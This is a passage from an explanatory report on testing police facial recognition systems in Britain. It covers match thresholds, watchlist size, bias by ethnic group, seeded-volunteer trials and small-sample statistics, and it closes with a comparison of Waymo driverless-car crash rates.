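Correcting for list length can change the apparent size of an improvement. Mansfield compares NEC's newer software, which had a rate of 0.017% with 10,000 images, with an earlier version that had a rate of about 0.1% with 2,000 to 4,000 images. With 10,000 images, the older version would have had a rate of roughly 0.25% to 0.5%, so the improvement was about 15-fold to 30-fold, not the sixfold that the uncorrected rates suggest.

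The false alert rate also depends on who is on the list. People are most often mistaken for others of their own sex and ethnic group, so a group with more images on the list tends to get more false alerts. Mansfield estimated this effect for two hypothetical lists, one with 10,000 images matching the mix of people arrested in London and one with 1,000 matching arrests in South Wales. At a threshold of 0.56, the software would falsely match about one Black woman in 920 and one White man in 5,800 with the London list. With the Welsh list, White men had the highest rate, at one in 32,000, while the rate for Black women was below one in 100,000. The figures for White men come from very few high scores, so the exact ratios are unreliable, but the group most at risk of a false match can still differ between places that use the same software and threshold.

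### Searching stored police photographs

The clearest record of a police threshold changing under pressure comes from a different use of facial recognition, retrospective search. An officer submits a picture of an unknown person, perhaps from a security camera or doorbell, and the software looks for similar faces in the Police National Database. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), the database holds about 19 million custody images, and the police run around 25,000 searches a month. Here the threshold sets how similar a face must be to appear in the results.

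The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), which the government published that December, gives the test results for Cognitec's software. The testers ran 3,513 searches for recruits whose photographs were in a database of 180,000 images and 3,914 for recruits whose photographs were not. With no threshold, the software put the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. But a search without a threshold always returns somebody, even when the person sought is not in the database, so the testers also measured errors at a range of thresholds. In the table, the false match rate is the share of searches for an absent person that returned at least one wrong face above the threshold.

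| Threshold | Recognition rate | False match rate: White | Asian | Black | White women | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 0.1% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 3.2% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 14.9% | 71.6% |

Lowering the match threshold reduced the ratio between the false match rates for Black and White women but widened the gap between them. At 0.80, the rate for Black women was about 100 times the rate for White women, a gap of about 10 percentage points. At 0.75, it was 12 times as high, with a gap of about 35 points, and at 0.70 about five times as high, with a gap of about 57 points. The software can therefore look fairer by ratio at a lower threshold, even though far more women of both groups are at risk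 of a false match. Any statement that software is "100 times worse" for one group needs to include both the threshold and the underlying rates.

Raising the threshold to 0.90 removed the false matches but made the software recognise some groups better than others. It found 98% of the Asian recruits, 91% of the White recruits and 87% of the Black recruits, and these differences were statistically significant. The laboratory focused its equity assessment on the people in the database, because a false match could make them suspects in somebody else's crime. A police force would also care about the suspects the software failed to find.

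These rates don't predict the results of real searches. The national database is about 100 times larger than the test database, which should make false matches more common at any threshold. Police images are often worse than the test photographs, which lowers the scores of correct matches and may require a different threshold.

### How the police raised the threshold and lowered it again

The Home Office commissioned the test in the winter of 2023. The laboratory sent the Home Office its first findings, which pointed to a possible bias, in March 2024, according to a minister's written answer in Parallel Parliament's *Police* (2026). Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, according to internal documents reported in Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold, which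 greatly reduced the bias but also cut the share of searches that returned a potential match from 56% to 14%. A month later, the council reversed the decision because forces complained that they were getting fewer leads.

Ministers first heard of the bias in October 2024. The laboratory delivered its final report in April 2025, and the government published an updated version on 4 December. The next day the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, complained in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it had learned of the bias only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies.

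The police chiefs had a reason to worry about the higher threshold. At 25,000 searches a month, it would cut the number of searches with a potential match from about 14,000 to 3,500, and a search that returns nothing does not help to solve a crime. In the documents, forces called the search "a once effective tactic" that now gave results of limited benefit. Trained officers are also supposed to check every result before anyone acts on it.

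But the fall from 56% to 14% does not measure how many useful leads the police lost, because a potential match may be the wrong person. In the laboratory's test, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 reduced recognition by only seven percentage points. If the police made a change of similar size, most of the matches that disappeared were wrong, real police images score far lower than the test photographs, or both. To find out, the police could have run a sample of searches at both thresholds and investigated the people who appeared only at the lower one.

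Scottish figures suggest that useful leads are much rarer than potential matches. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search* counted 57 positive matches or leads from Police Scotland's 3,813 searches of the same database, or 1.5%. The comparison is not direct, since the Scottish count may use a stricter definition of a match, but it is a reason to doubt that a high return rate means the tool is effective.

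The argument that officers will catch the errors also looks weaker after a 2026 inspection. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's account of the findings, some investigators did not know that a match was intelligence, not evidence, and some made too few further enquiries before acting. Others had submitted pictures that were blurred or showed several faces. The inspectors still found bias in the algorithm. By November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, but Wilding and Boffey note that nobody knows how many people the police questioned after a false match. The Association of Police and Crime Commissioners said that the lack of known harm was "more by luck than design", according to the technology news site DIGIT.

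The public still cannot tell which row of the laboratory's table applies, because the Home Office and the police chiefs refused to disclose the current threshold to Wilding and Boffey. The Home Office said that at the operational setting, the software returns the right person in over 99% of searches when that person is in the database. In the laboratory's table, recognition reaches 99% only at thresholds of 0.80 and below. If the department took its figure from this test, the police were using a threshold at which the false match rate for Black people was at least 5.5%. The rate for White people at 0.80 was 0.04%. The department described the disparity as a problem in "a limited set of circumstances", but the public does not know whether those include ordinary use.

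### Who chooses the setting, and when

Each police force that uses live facial recognition chooses its own match threshold, and POST, the British Parliament's science and technology office, counted 13 such forces in England and Wales by March 2026. A force can meet the College of Policing's ceiling on false alerts with many combinations of threshold and watchlist. For the national database, police chiefs chose the threshold collectively. The government plans an independent watchdog for police use of such technology, according to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026). Requiring forces to publish their thresholds would be a sensible early step for the watchdog.

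Testers who choose a setting after seeing the results can pick one that flatters the software or one that makes a problem look worse, so the timing of the choice also matters. The National Physical Laboratory fixed its standard for statistical significance, the conventional 5% level, before its NEC and Corsight tests. NEC's default threshold and the College's ceiling also existed before the tests that used them. Other choices came later. Mansfield loosened NEC's face detection settings after a first run, partly because extreme heat had disabled the cameras in Cardiff and the replacement produced smaller, less frontal faces. In the Cognitec test, the laboratory analysed false matches at 0.80 because differences between groups were visible there, and recognition at 0.90 because there were no false matches but recognition still varied.

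The laboratory disclosed these decisions, and they were reasonable for studying how the software behaves. They are less suitable for predicting its performance in use, because settings tuned on one set of video tend to perform somewhat better on that video than on new footage. A pilot can avoid this problem by using its first few days to choose the settings, then fixing them and counting only the results from later days.

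An error rate is of little use outside the trial unless the threshold and watchlist size are reported with it. NEC's software had false alert rates from zero to 1.15% on the same video with the same 178,000-image watchlist, depending on the threshold. Shortening the list to 1,000 images would cut each nonzero rate by a factor of 178. The National Physical Laboratory includes both conditions in the name of each figure, so FPIR(18000, 55) is the false alert rate with 18,000 images at a threshold of 55. That rate is 0.017%, so a force using the same software and threshold with 9,000 images could expect about half as many false alerts from a similar crowd.

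## How can a trial count the errors nobody sees?

The recognition rates for different thresholds all come from people whose identities the testers knew. In an ordinary deployment, if the software misses a wanted person, the day's figures look the same as if that person had not been there.

### What a live operation leaves out

Officers can also miss wanted people by dismissing correct alerts. The force then records a false alert, and the person who got away isn't counted as a miss. Officers rejected 16 of the 42 alerts in the London trials, so they could have made this mistake up to 16 times.

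Alerts that officers accept but do not follow up can distort the figures in the other direction. Essex Police's online results for 16 deployments count all 145 alerts as correct but record only 118 "positive interventions", so 27 alerts were not confirmed by a successful stop. Some may have been repeat alerts for the same person, and others for people whom officers lost in the crowd. If all 27 were wrong, 19% of the alerts would have been false instead of none. That is very unlikely, because the alerts that officers did follow up were rarely wrong, but the published counts cannot rule it out.

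Because the police see false alerts but not misses, they may be tempted to make the system too strict. After three false alerts in August 2025, Essex Police raised the minimum width at which the software tries to match a passing face from 50 pixels to 60. That probably prevents some false alerts, but it may also mean that some wanted people never get close enough to the camera for the software to compare their faces. The force's published figures would not show these misses.

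Replaying a trial's footage at a lower threshold can uncover some of the misses. *Equality impact assessment* (Jennings, 2026) describes how Essex Police did this after a deployment in Southend in October 2024. The cameras had scanned 39,401 faces against a watchlist of 1,322 and raised five alerts, one of them false. When staff replayed the video at a threshold of 40 instead of 55, the software flagged the same five people and four more, who appeared to match their watchlist photographs. If all four were on the list, the live system had found four of at least eight people on the list who passed the cameras, a recognition rate of 50% or less.

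Staff checked the four by eye, however, and Jennings calls the comparison inconclusive. A threshold of 40 also flags more people who aren't on the watchlist. At the rates the National Physical Laboratory measured for this software, a crowd and watchlist of that size would produce about eight false alerts if the crowd had the same ethnic mix as the laboratory's recruits, and about one if everyone in it were White. One or more of the four may therefore have been lookalikes. The replay would also have missed anyone who scored below 40 or whose face the camera never caught. Any force could still run this check with little effort, provided it does so before deleting the footage, which Essex Police do within 31 days.

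### Volunteers with transmitters in Berlin

Seeded volunteers are a more reliable remedy because they give the testers ground truth, a record of who walked past and when. In Berlin, the German rail operator and the federal police recruited 312 volunteers for the first phase and 201 for the second, and put their photographs on the watchlist. The volunteers carried transmitters that created this record automatically. The testers used the station's existing cameras and compared software from three suppliers. Yeung and Li consider that this design could, at least in theory, provide reliable and comprehensive data on how accurately the software matched faces.

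The trial benefited from having volunteers take part for six months or a year. Someone passing a camera for the sixtieth time has probably stopped thinking about it, and will walk more like an ordinary passenger than someone on a first visit. The rewards were less helpful, because everybody received a €25 gift card but a few of those who passed most often also won Apple watches, which gave volunteers a reason to pass more often. If the testers counted every passage equally, a volunteer who passed 500 times would have had as much influence on the result as 50 volunteers who passed ten times each. A trial can avoid this by working out a rate for each person and then averaging those rates, as the National Physical Laboratory does.

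A watchlist made up only of volunteers is very short, so a test with 312 images on the list is weak evidence of how many strangers the same software would flag with a list of several thousand.

### Did the British trials measure misses?

Yeung and Li say that the London and Welsh trials could not measure misses, but Mansfield reports a recognition rate of about 72% from the Metropolitan Police's trials.

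Both statements can be true, because they concern different people. At some deployments, the force put participants of known identity into the crowd, and the software recognised them on 72% of their passages. Nobody could calculate that rate for the suspects on the police watchlist. Yeung and Li are therefore right about the people the police were looking for, but they go too far in concluding that neither programme could produce reliable evidence of the software's accuracy. Their own account of the Welsh trials mentions a separate controlled test, in which the evaluators examined how the quality of the watchlist images affected the results.

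The seeded rate gives an estimate of how many wanted people the software missed. Across the ten London trials, officers confirmed ten correct matches. If the software recognised wanted people as often as it recognised the participants, about 14 of them passed the cameras and four were missed. But this assumes that wanted people walk, dress and look in photographs as the participants did, and the trials could not test this.

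Volunteers also solve a problem with measuring bias. Yeung and Li point out that the police had to guess the ethnicity of people who triggered alerts, whereas volunteers can report their own. This matters even more for misses, because the police cannot even guess the ethnicity of someone they never noticed.

### How the 2022 data set was made

The National Physical Laboratory's 2022 data set, the source of both the NEC and the Corsight results, is the most thorough of the British efforts. Most of the 401 recruits (405 in Mansfield's original report) came from agencies that supply film extras. The Metropolitan Police also provided cadets aged 12 to 18 so that the test would include children.

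Each recruit wore a lanyard with a number and a barcode, and was asked to walk past the cameras ten times. Staff scanned the barcode after each walk to log the time. The route took at least a minute, because NEC's software ignores a second alert for the same person within 30 seconds, and a faster lap could have looked like a miss. The log contains 3,988 walks.

The laboratory then ran the saved video against two watchlists, so that each walk tested the software for both misses and false alerts. The first list contained the recruits' photographs and about 178,000 police custody images, and the software had to pick out each recruit. A walk in the barcode log without a correct match counted as a miss. The second list contained only the custody images, so any match for a recruit was a false alert.

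That works only if none of the recruits has a custody record. The testers looked into six suspiciously high scores between a recruit and a custody photograph, and removed four people from the custody set. Otherwise, correct matches would have been counted as errors.

About 132,000 other people walked through the zone during the five deployments. They gave the software a realistic workload, but the testers could not identify them and so discarded all their matches. The testers calculated both error rates from the recruits alone.

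Saving the video also let the laboratory test the same walks at many thresholds and, more than two years later, with another company's product. In a live trial, each threshold would need its own crowd, so differences in the results could come from the crowds as well as the thresholds.

### How recruits differ from wanted people

The recruits were easier to recognise than many of the people the police look for. The laboratory told them to walk through the zone and not to look down at their phones. Mansfield acknowledges that some people in a real crowd hide their faces, deliberately or not, and explains that the study was concerned with the faces the software processed. The result is a fair measure of the matching software, but it probably overestimates how many fugitives a deployment would catch.

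The photographs were also unusually good. Staff took them indoors on the same day as the walks, with even lighting and the recruit facing the camera. Photographs on police watchlists can be much worse. South Wales Police used images from social media in its trials, which reportedly reduced the system's performance considerably. In Southend, the false alert came from a thumbnail that someone had uploaded instead of the original photograph. Jennings also cites European research showing that matching becomes less reliable when a photograph of a child is more than five years old, an effect that same-day photographs remove.

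Testers can include harder cases. The Nice trial had one volunteer in disguise and another whose photograph was 40 years old. But only eight people took part in that test, too few to show how often the system fails on such cases. The city still declared the trial a success.

The effect of the sunny weather is less clear. Bright sunshine lights faces well, but it also casts shadows over the eyes and leads people to wear hats and sunglasses. Some features of the study may even have made the software look worse than it is. For example, the saved video was compressed, which Mansfield thinks may have reduced accuracy.

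The data also cannot show how often an officer would have dismissed a correct match. If the software recognises 89% of wanted people and officers wrongly reject one correct alert in ten, the police will act on about 80% of them. A trial could measure the officers' error rate by adding volunteers to the live watchlist without telling the officers who judge the alerts. The extra alerts would interrupt the operation, but a force could set aside a few hours for the test.

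### The same company's software on a street in Chelmsford

In February 2025, University of Cambridge researchers tested the Corsight software that Essex Police use. They had 188 actors walk past cameras on police vans during live deployments in Chelmsford, according to Wilding and Booth's *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*. The force published Matt Bland and Jacob Verrey's report on the test in March 2026. At a threshold of 55, the system correctly identified 50.7% of the people on the watchlist, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*. The figure was 89% at the same threshold in the National Physical Laboratory's replay of the 2022 video.

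The difference is far too large to be chance, and the threshold does not explain it, because the laboratory's recognition rate was 83% even at a threshold of 63. The most likely causes are the cameras and the conditions on the street. The 2022 deployments normally used two cameras to cover the zone. With the single replacement camera in Cardiff, recognition by NEC's software fell significantly until the testers adjusted the settings. A van in Chelmsford in February may have had a similar disadvantage and worse light. The two teams may also have tested different versions of the software or used watchlist photographs of different quality.

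For Essex, the field test is probably the better guide, since it used the force's own equipment on one of its own streets. The laboratory result shows what the software can do with good video. By February 2026, Essex Police had recorded 350 correct alerts. If the system recognised 89% of the wanted people who passed, it missed about 43, and if it recognised 50.7%, it missed about 340. The force's published record would be the same in either case.

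The field test also found that the system was about ten percentage points more likely to recognise Black participants than White participants. Among the laboratory's recruits, the difference was smaller and not statistically significant. Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026) reports that the force found no disparity after an alert, a stop or an arrest in its earlier deployments. But that analysis covers only people who triggered an alert, so it could not show whether White people on the watchlist were more likely to walk past unnoticed.

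Essex Police paused their deployments after the Cambridge findings and resumed them in April 2026, still at a threshold of 55, although the Cambridge researchers had recommended a lower one. Paul Taylor, the police's chief scientific adviser, told the force that lowering it to 51 would add only 1.7% to identifications, which was not necessarily worth 0.23% more false alarms. Both numbers come from the laboratory's results, and the second appears to be for a watchlist of 180,000 images. Essex's lists average about 2,000 images, which would mean about one extra false alert per 39,000 faces. The benefit could be larger than 1.7% if the system is missing half of the wanted people and many of them score just below 55. The Cambridge data could help settle this, since the researchers measured recognition at several thresholds.

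Essex's Data Ethics Committee (2025), which advises public bodies in the county, had urged the force to bring the two research teams together to work out why their results differed. In its public explanation of the studies, the force does not mention the gap in recognition or give either figure, 50.7% or 89%, and says that both studies showed the algorithm performing "at a high level". Corsight has since changed the software to reduce the disparity between groups, so another seeded test on the streets of Essex would be needed to find out how many people it misses now.

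## How many cases does a pilot need?

The result of even a well-designed seeded test depends partly on chance. If the Cambridge researchers had sent another 188 actors past the same cameras in Chelmsford, they would have measured a slightly different recognition rate. How much the result varies depends mainly on the number of cases. Many pilots contain very few of the cases that matter most, such as wrong stops or serious accidents.

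### What eight correct alerts out of 42 can show

Statisticians express the uncertainty as a confidence interval, a range of true rates that fit the data reasonably well. At the usual 95% level, the range contains the true rate in about 95 of 100 studies. In the London trials, identity checks confirmed 8 of 42 alerts, or 19%. If the true rate were 5%, eight or more of 42 alerts would be correct only about once in a thousand times, so 5% is hard to believe. A true rate of 15% or 25% could easily produce eight.

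| Result | Count | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| London trials, alerts confirmed as correct | 8 of 42 | 19% | 10% to 33% |
| London trials, stops that found the right person | 8 of 22 | 36% | 20% to 57% |
| Oxford Circus, February 2020, false alerts | 7 of 8 | 87.5% | 53% to 98% |
| Western Australia, 2026, incorrect alerts | 9 of 292 | 3.1% | 1.6% to 5.8% |

The interval for London's alerts is well below 50%, so identity checks would very likely have confirmed only a minority of them. The interval for stops includes 50%, so the trials cannot show that officers would stop the wrong person more than half the time.

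The interval's width shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, so halving it takes about four times as many cases. The London evaluators would have needed roughly 240 alerts to measure the share of confirmed alerts to within five percentage points. At seven alerts per deployment, that would have taken about 34 deployments instead of six.

A small sample matters less when the difference is very large. Even if the true share of false alerts in 2020 was only 53%, the low end of the Oxford Circus interval, its fall to 0.56% by 2025 was a relative reduction of about 99%.

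When errors are rare, the precision of an estimated error rate depends more on the number of errors than on the number of faces scanned. The Metropolitan Police had ten false alerts in three million faces and British Transport Police had one in 330,000, so both had a rate of about 0.0003%. But the confidence interval is about 0.0002% to 0.0006% for the Metropolitan Police and almost zero to 0.0017% for British Transport Police.

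All these intervals account only for chance. They do not correct for the 20 London alerts that nobody checked, or for anything else that might make a trial's cases unrepresentative.

### When a trial finds no errors

A pilot with no errors at all still leaves room for a real error rate. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest rate that would still give a clean result 5% of the time is the solution of:

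(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

If a pilot has no errors in *n* cases, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three, and it is very close when the rate is small. After 300 cases without an error, a true rate of up to about 1% is still plausible.

An organisation can also use the rule to decide how large a pilot to run. For example, showing that the system at Holyhead port met its 0.1% target required at least 3,000 faces without a false alert. The trial had about 7,500 faces and no false alerts, so the true rate was probably below 0.04%, assuming that each face belonged to a different traveller. A single false alert would have raised this limit to about 4.7/*n*, or 0.06%, still within the target.

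The National Physical Laboratory's tests are harder to interpret. At their highest settings, 0.64 for NEC's software and 63 for Corsight's, neither product raised a false alert in about 4,000 walks. For NEC's software with the full list of 178,000 images, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.075% on the false alert rate. Scaled down to a list of 10,000, the limit is 0.004%, the same as Mansfield's. But this calculation treats the walks as independent tests, and only about 400 people took part.

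### Why ten walks are not ten tests

The software raises a false alert when a passer-by looks like somebody on the list, and that resemblance lasts from one walk to the next. At NEC's default settings, ten false alerts came from six recruits. With Corsight's software at a threshold of 55, seven came from three recruits. If false alerts had been spread at random over the walks, the chance of any recruit setting off two or more would have been only about one in 20, but one woman set off about five.

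The National Physical Laboratory reported a recognition rate of 89.3% for Corsight's software, with a standard error (the typical size of the chance error) of 0.9 percentage points. If all 3,988 walks had been independent, the standard error would have been about 0.5 points. About 1,200 independent walks would have given the same precision, and the equivalent for false alerts is about 1,000. Asking each recruit to walk ten times therefore gave more precision than asking them to walk once, but much less than the same number of walks by different people would have given.

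When a test finds no false matches, it is safer to count people. Three divided by 400 is 0.75%, so NEC's software could still falsely match up to 0.75% of people with somebody on the full list at a threshold of 0.64. With a list of 10,000 images, that figure falls to about 0.04%, or one passer-by in 2,400, which is ten times Mansfield's limit.

The results are much less certain for smaller groups, such as the 60 Black women among the recruits. If the software falsely matched none of them, up to 5% of Black women could still be liable to a false match against the full list. With a list of 18,000 images, the limit would be 0.5%, five times the College of Policing's suggested ceiling. The true rate is probably far lower, because false alerts became steadily rarer as the laboratory raised the threshold, a trend the rule of three ignores. But zero false matches among 60 women would not be enough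 on its own to establish that the rate for Black women is below the ceiling.

### Seven people and the claim of no bias

The Metropolitan Police cite Mansfield's study when they say their system shows no significant bias at a threshold of 0.60 or above. In August 2025, Pete Fussey, who co-wrote the independent report on the London trials, objected that this conclusion rests on seven false matches. He called that "a weak statistical basis" for universal claims, according to Biometric Update's *Police claims on live facial recognition bias not supported by facts*.

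Mansfield's table strengthens the objection. Of the seven recruits the software falsely matched at 0.60 with the looser detection settings, four were Asian, three were Black and none was White. White people made up 170 of the 405 recruits. If the software had been equally likely to falsely match anyone, the chance that all seven came from the other 58% would be 0.58 to the seventh power, or about 2%, which is below the laboratory's 5% threshold for statistical significance.

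The laboratory used other tests and found no significant difference. Such a finding is weak evidence that the groups are treated alike unless the study had enough statistical power, which is the probability of detecting a difference that exists.

Suppose the software would falsely match 1% of White people and 3% of Black people against the full list. With 170 White and 111 Black recruits, a standard test would detect this difference in only about one study in six. To detect it four times out of five, the laboratory would have needed about 770 people in each group.

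Under the laboratory's equity test, a smaller study is more likely to clear the software because it has less power to detect problems. The laboratory acknowledges in its 2026 report that recruiting fewer people would have given the study less power.

At a threshold of 0.60, NEC's software recognised Black women on 83% of their walks and the other groups on 90%. If there were no true difference, a gap at least that large would arise by chance 5.1% of the time. This is just above the 5% cut-off, so Mansfield classed the difference as not significant. The data are consistent with a true gap between about zero and 14 percentage points. Corsight's software recognised Black women on 88% of the same walks, close to its 89% for everyone, so the Black women in the trial were probably not unusually hard to recognise.

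Fussey also said, incorrectly, that the study had not assessed false matches at 0.64, the setting the Metropolitan Police use. Mansfield tested that setting and found no false matches, which left nothing to compare between ethnic groups. Fussey also considered 34.5 hours of testing short by international standards. A longer test with the same 405 people would have added little, for the same reason that extra walks added little.

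### Tests chosen after seeing the data

The 2% figure is also weak because it comes from a comparison chosen after the results were known. Someone who sees that none of the seven recruits is White will naturally calculate the chance of that, but might have calculated the chance of no Black recruits if that had been the result. Seven randomly chosen recruits would leave out at least one of the three main ethnic groups about 27% of the time, so some pattern of this kind is not surprising.

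On the other hand, critics had worried about bias against minorities long before this study, so the comparison was an obvious one to make. The same software showed a clear disparity at lower thresholds, and at 0.56 the probability of such an imbalance arising by chance was below 1%. Mansfield expects false alerts to fall disproportionately on Black and Asian people at settings that produce more of them. The disparity most likely continues above 0.60, but with too few false alerts for this study to measure it.

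Age is harder to explain by chance. All seven recruits were between 21 and 30, an age group that made up only about a quarter of the walks. The chance that all seven would fall into the same age group, whichever of the study's four it was, is about 1 in 4,000. Even with 20 equally interesting patterns to look for, the chance of finding one this extreme would be about 0.5%. Yet Mansfield reports no significant imbalance by age at this threshold either. The pattern is weaker with the default detection settings, where five of six recruits were in that age group.

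A study that makes many comparisons will turn up some significant differences by luck. Running 20 independent tests on a system with no bias, each at the 5% level, gives a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. The usual remedy is to require stronger evidence from each test, for example by dividing the 5% by the number of tests. Mansfield did not make this correction, which the laboratory's 2026 report calls "beyond the scope".

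Correcting for multiple comparisons would have made bias even harder to find, so leaving out the correction does not explain why the laboratory found none at 0.60. A correction would, however, weaken the evidence for some of the differences it did find. At a threshold of 40, Corsight's software recognised some ethnic groups significantly better than others (p = 0.043). That result would no longer be significant after correcting for just the four comparisons in the same table. The differences in false alerts at the same threshold (p < 0.001) would still be significant.

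The better solution is to recruit new people and name the comparisons before the first walk. If testers had predicted that people in their twenties would set off more false alerts, and then found the same pattern in a second group of 400, the result would be much more convincing than any calculation on the original seven.

### Driverless cars and rare harms

Deaths on the road are so rare that even a large trial may contain none. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they were as safe as human drivers. Human drivers in America had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that its rate was no higher. That would take 100 cars more than 12 years, driving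 day and night at 25 miles an hour. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. Testers of language models face the same problem with very rare failures, and try to forecast them from more common ones.

Ten years later, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, compared Waymo's driverless taxis with human drivers. It covers 50 million driverless miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin up to the end of 2024, and 222 billion miles driven by humans in the same urban areas, excluding motorways. In the table, a ratio below 1 means that Waymo's cars crashed less often than human drivers.

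| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Expected at the human rate | Ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All that a person would probably report to police | 64 | 203 | 0.32 | 0.25 to 0.40 |
| With a non-fatal injury | 14 | 74 | 0.19 | 0.11 to 0.32 |
| Another vehicle ran into the back of the car | 13 | 22 | 0.60 | 0.35 to 1.03 |
| Involving a pedestrian | 1 | 4 | 0.24 | 0.03 to 1.69 |
| Involving a cyclist | 3 | 2.5 | 1.19 | 0.38 to 3.69 |
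| Fatal | 0 | 1.1 | 0 | not given |

The evidence is strong that Waymo's cars had fewer crashes overall and fewer with injuries. The evidence on cyclists is nearly useless, because it fits anything from a 62% lower crash rate to one almost four times as high. According to the study's summary, other vehicles rear-ended Waymo's cars 40% less often, but the interval around that estimate just includes no difference. In Austin, Waymo's crash rate was 3% higher than the human rate, based on two crashes. With one crash instead of two, it would have been 48% lower.

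The absence of deaths is also weak evidence. At the human rate, the cars would average about 1.1 fatal crashes over that distance and have a one in three chance of having none. By the rule of three, driverless cars would need to drive about 136 million miles in these cities without a fatal crash to show that they are no worse than people.

The 222 billion human miles do little to narrow these intervals. Waymo shows this on its safety website by keeping the driverless data fixed at 34 crashes in 71 million miles and varying the number of human miles. Beyond about 100 million human miles, the interval hardly changes, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 34 crashes. A police pilot has the same limitation. Comparing 400 recruits with a longer watchlist produces more false matches, but the sample is still 400 people.

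The definition of a crash can affect the result more than chance does. Waymo has to report even slight contacts to the federal regulator, whereas people often don't report minor crashes. Teoh and colleagues read the written accounts and counted 25 driverless Waymo crashes that they were sure a reasonable person would have reported, plus 39 they were unsure about. Counting only the 25 would have made Waymo's rate 88% lower than the human rate instead of 68% lower. Counting all 372 incidents on public roads would have made it 83% higher, although that comparison would be unfair to Waymo. Including the unsure cases was cautious, but the interval of 0.25 to 0.40 doesn't account for uncertainty about which incidents to count.

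Waymo's own figures cover 271.3 million driverless miles, up to June 2026. They show 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than the company's estimate for human drivers, which implies about three such crashes where 58 would be expected. Allowing for chance, the reduction is still at least about 85%. The extra mileage also gives a clearer result for cyclists. Waymo counts nine crashes that injured a cyclist, against 65 expected.

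The website lists a 100% reduction for three cities because no serious crashes happened there, but the strength of that evidence differs greatly between the cities.

| City | Driverless miles | Serious crashes expected at the human rate | Chance that human drivers would also have had none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 10 | below 0.01% |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 3.6 | 3% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 1.9 | 15% |

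Deaths remain the least certain outcome, partly because Waymo counts them together with serious injuries. If the human rate from the four-city study applied to all 271 million miles, we would expect human drivers to have about six fatal crashes. If none of Waymo's three serious crashes was fatal, that would be strong evidence of fewer deaths, because human drivers would have no fatal crashes over that distance only about once in 400 times. If all three were fatal, the evidence would be much weaker, because human drivers would have three or fewer about 15% of the time.

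## Does a pilot's result hold in other places and at later times?

A confidence interval accounts only for chance variation in which cases were sampled under the pilot's conditions. An organisation usually wants to know how the system will work somewhere else or next year, when the people, place, equipment, staff, workload and software version may all be different. Collecting more cases at the same site does not show how the system would perform after these changes.

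### Five days with the same software

The National Physical Laboratory's five recording days in 2022 show how much the recognition rate can vary even when the software and threshold stay fixed. The table gives each day's rate for NEC's software at a threshold of 0.60 and Corsight's at a threshold of 55.

| Day and place | Estimated crowd | Recruits | NEC | Corsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 July, Oxford Street | 24,000 | 71 | 90% | 84% |
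| 14 July, Oxford Street | 35,000 | 60 | 91% | 91% |
| 16 July, Oxford Street | 38,000 | 89 | 83% | 85% |
| 28 July, Piccadilly Circus | 28,000 | 136 | 89% | 93% |
| 13 August, Cardiff | 7,000 | 45 | 94% | 91% |

A police force that tested both products only on 7 July would have found NEC's better by six percentage points. If it had tested them only at Piccadilly Circus, it would have preferred Corsight's. Both products processed the same video, so a day that is hard for one may not be hard for the other.

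Most of the variation appeared on a single street, Oxford Street, where NEC's rate varied by eight percentage points over three days and Corsight's by seven, compared with 11 and nine over all five days. Crowding explains part of this. Mansfield found that NEC's software recognised 91% of recruits when up to 70 people a minute walked towards the camera, and 85% when there were more. But the recruits also changed from day to day. The young police cadets all came on 16 July, the busiest day, so the effects of age, height and crowding are hard to separate.

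For Corsight's software, the National Physical Laboratory found slightly more variation between days than between ethnic and gender groups. More Black recruits attended on 28 July, the day with the highest recognition rate, which the laboratory says contributed to the differences between groups. If the ethnic mix of recruits differs between sites, evaluators can therefore mistake an effect of place for an effect of ethnicity, or the reverse.

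NEC's five daily rates average 89%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 84% to 94%. A force planning one more deployment needs a wider range, because a single day can be much better or worse than the average. If future days vary as these five did, the range for a sixth is about 77% to 100%. Corsight's figures give almost the same range.

Even that range applies only to another bright summer day with similar cameras. In Chelmsford in February 2025, Corsight's software recognised only 50.7% of the Cambridge researchers' actors at the same threshold, and the results from the five summer days gave no reason to expect a rate that low.

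### Photographs, light and crowds in South Wales

South Wales Police's trials of facial recognition show what happens when an organisation changes several things at once. *An Evaluation of South Wales Police's Use of Automated Facial Recognition* (Davies, Innes and Dawson, 2018) covers them from the Champions League final in June 2017 to the Six Nations rugby in early 2018. Its count of correct alerts relies on the operators' judgement. The first row also includes alerts for police officers whom the force had put on a list to test the system.

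| Event | NEC algorithm | Threshold | Alerts | Judged correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Champions League final | old | 0.55 | 2,632 | 78 (3%) |
| Elvis festival, Porthcawl | old | 0.60 | 18 | 11 (61%) |
| Boxing match, Cardiff | mostly old | 0.57 | 60 | 5 (8%) |
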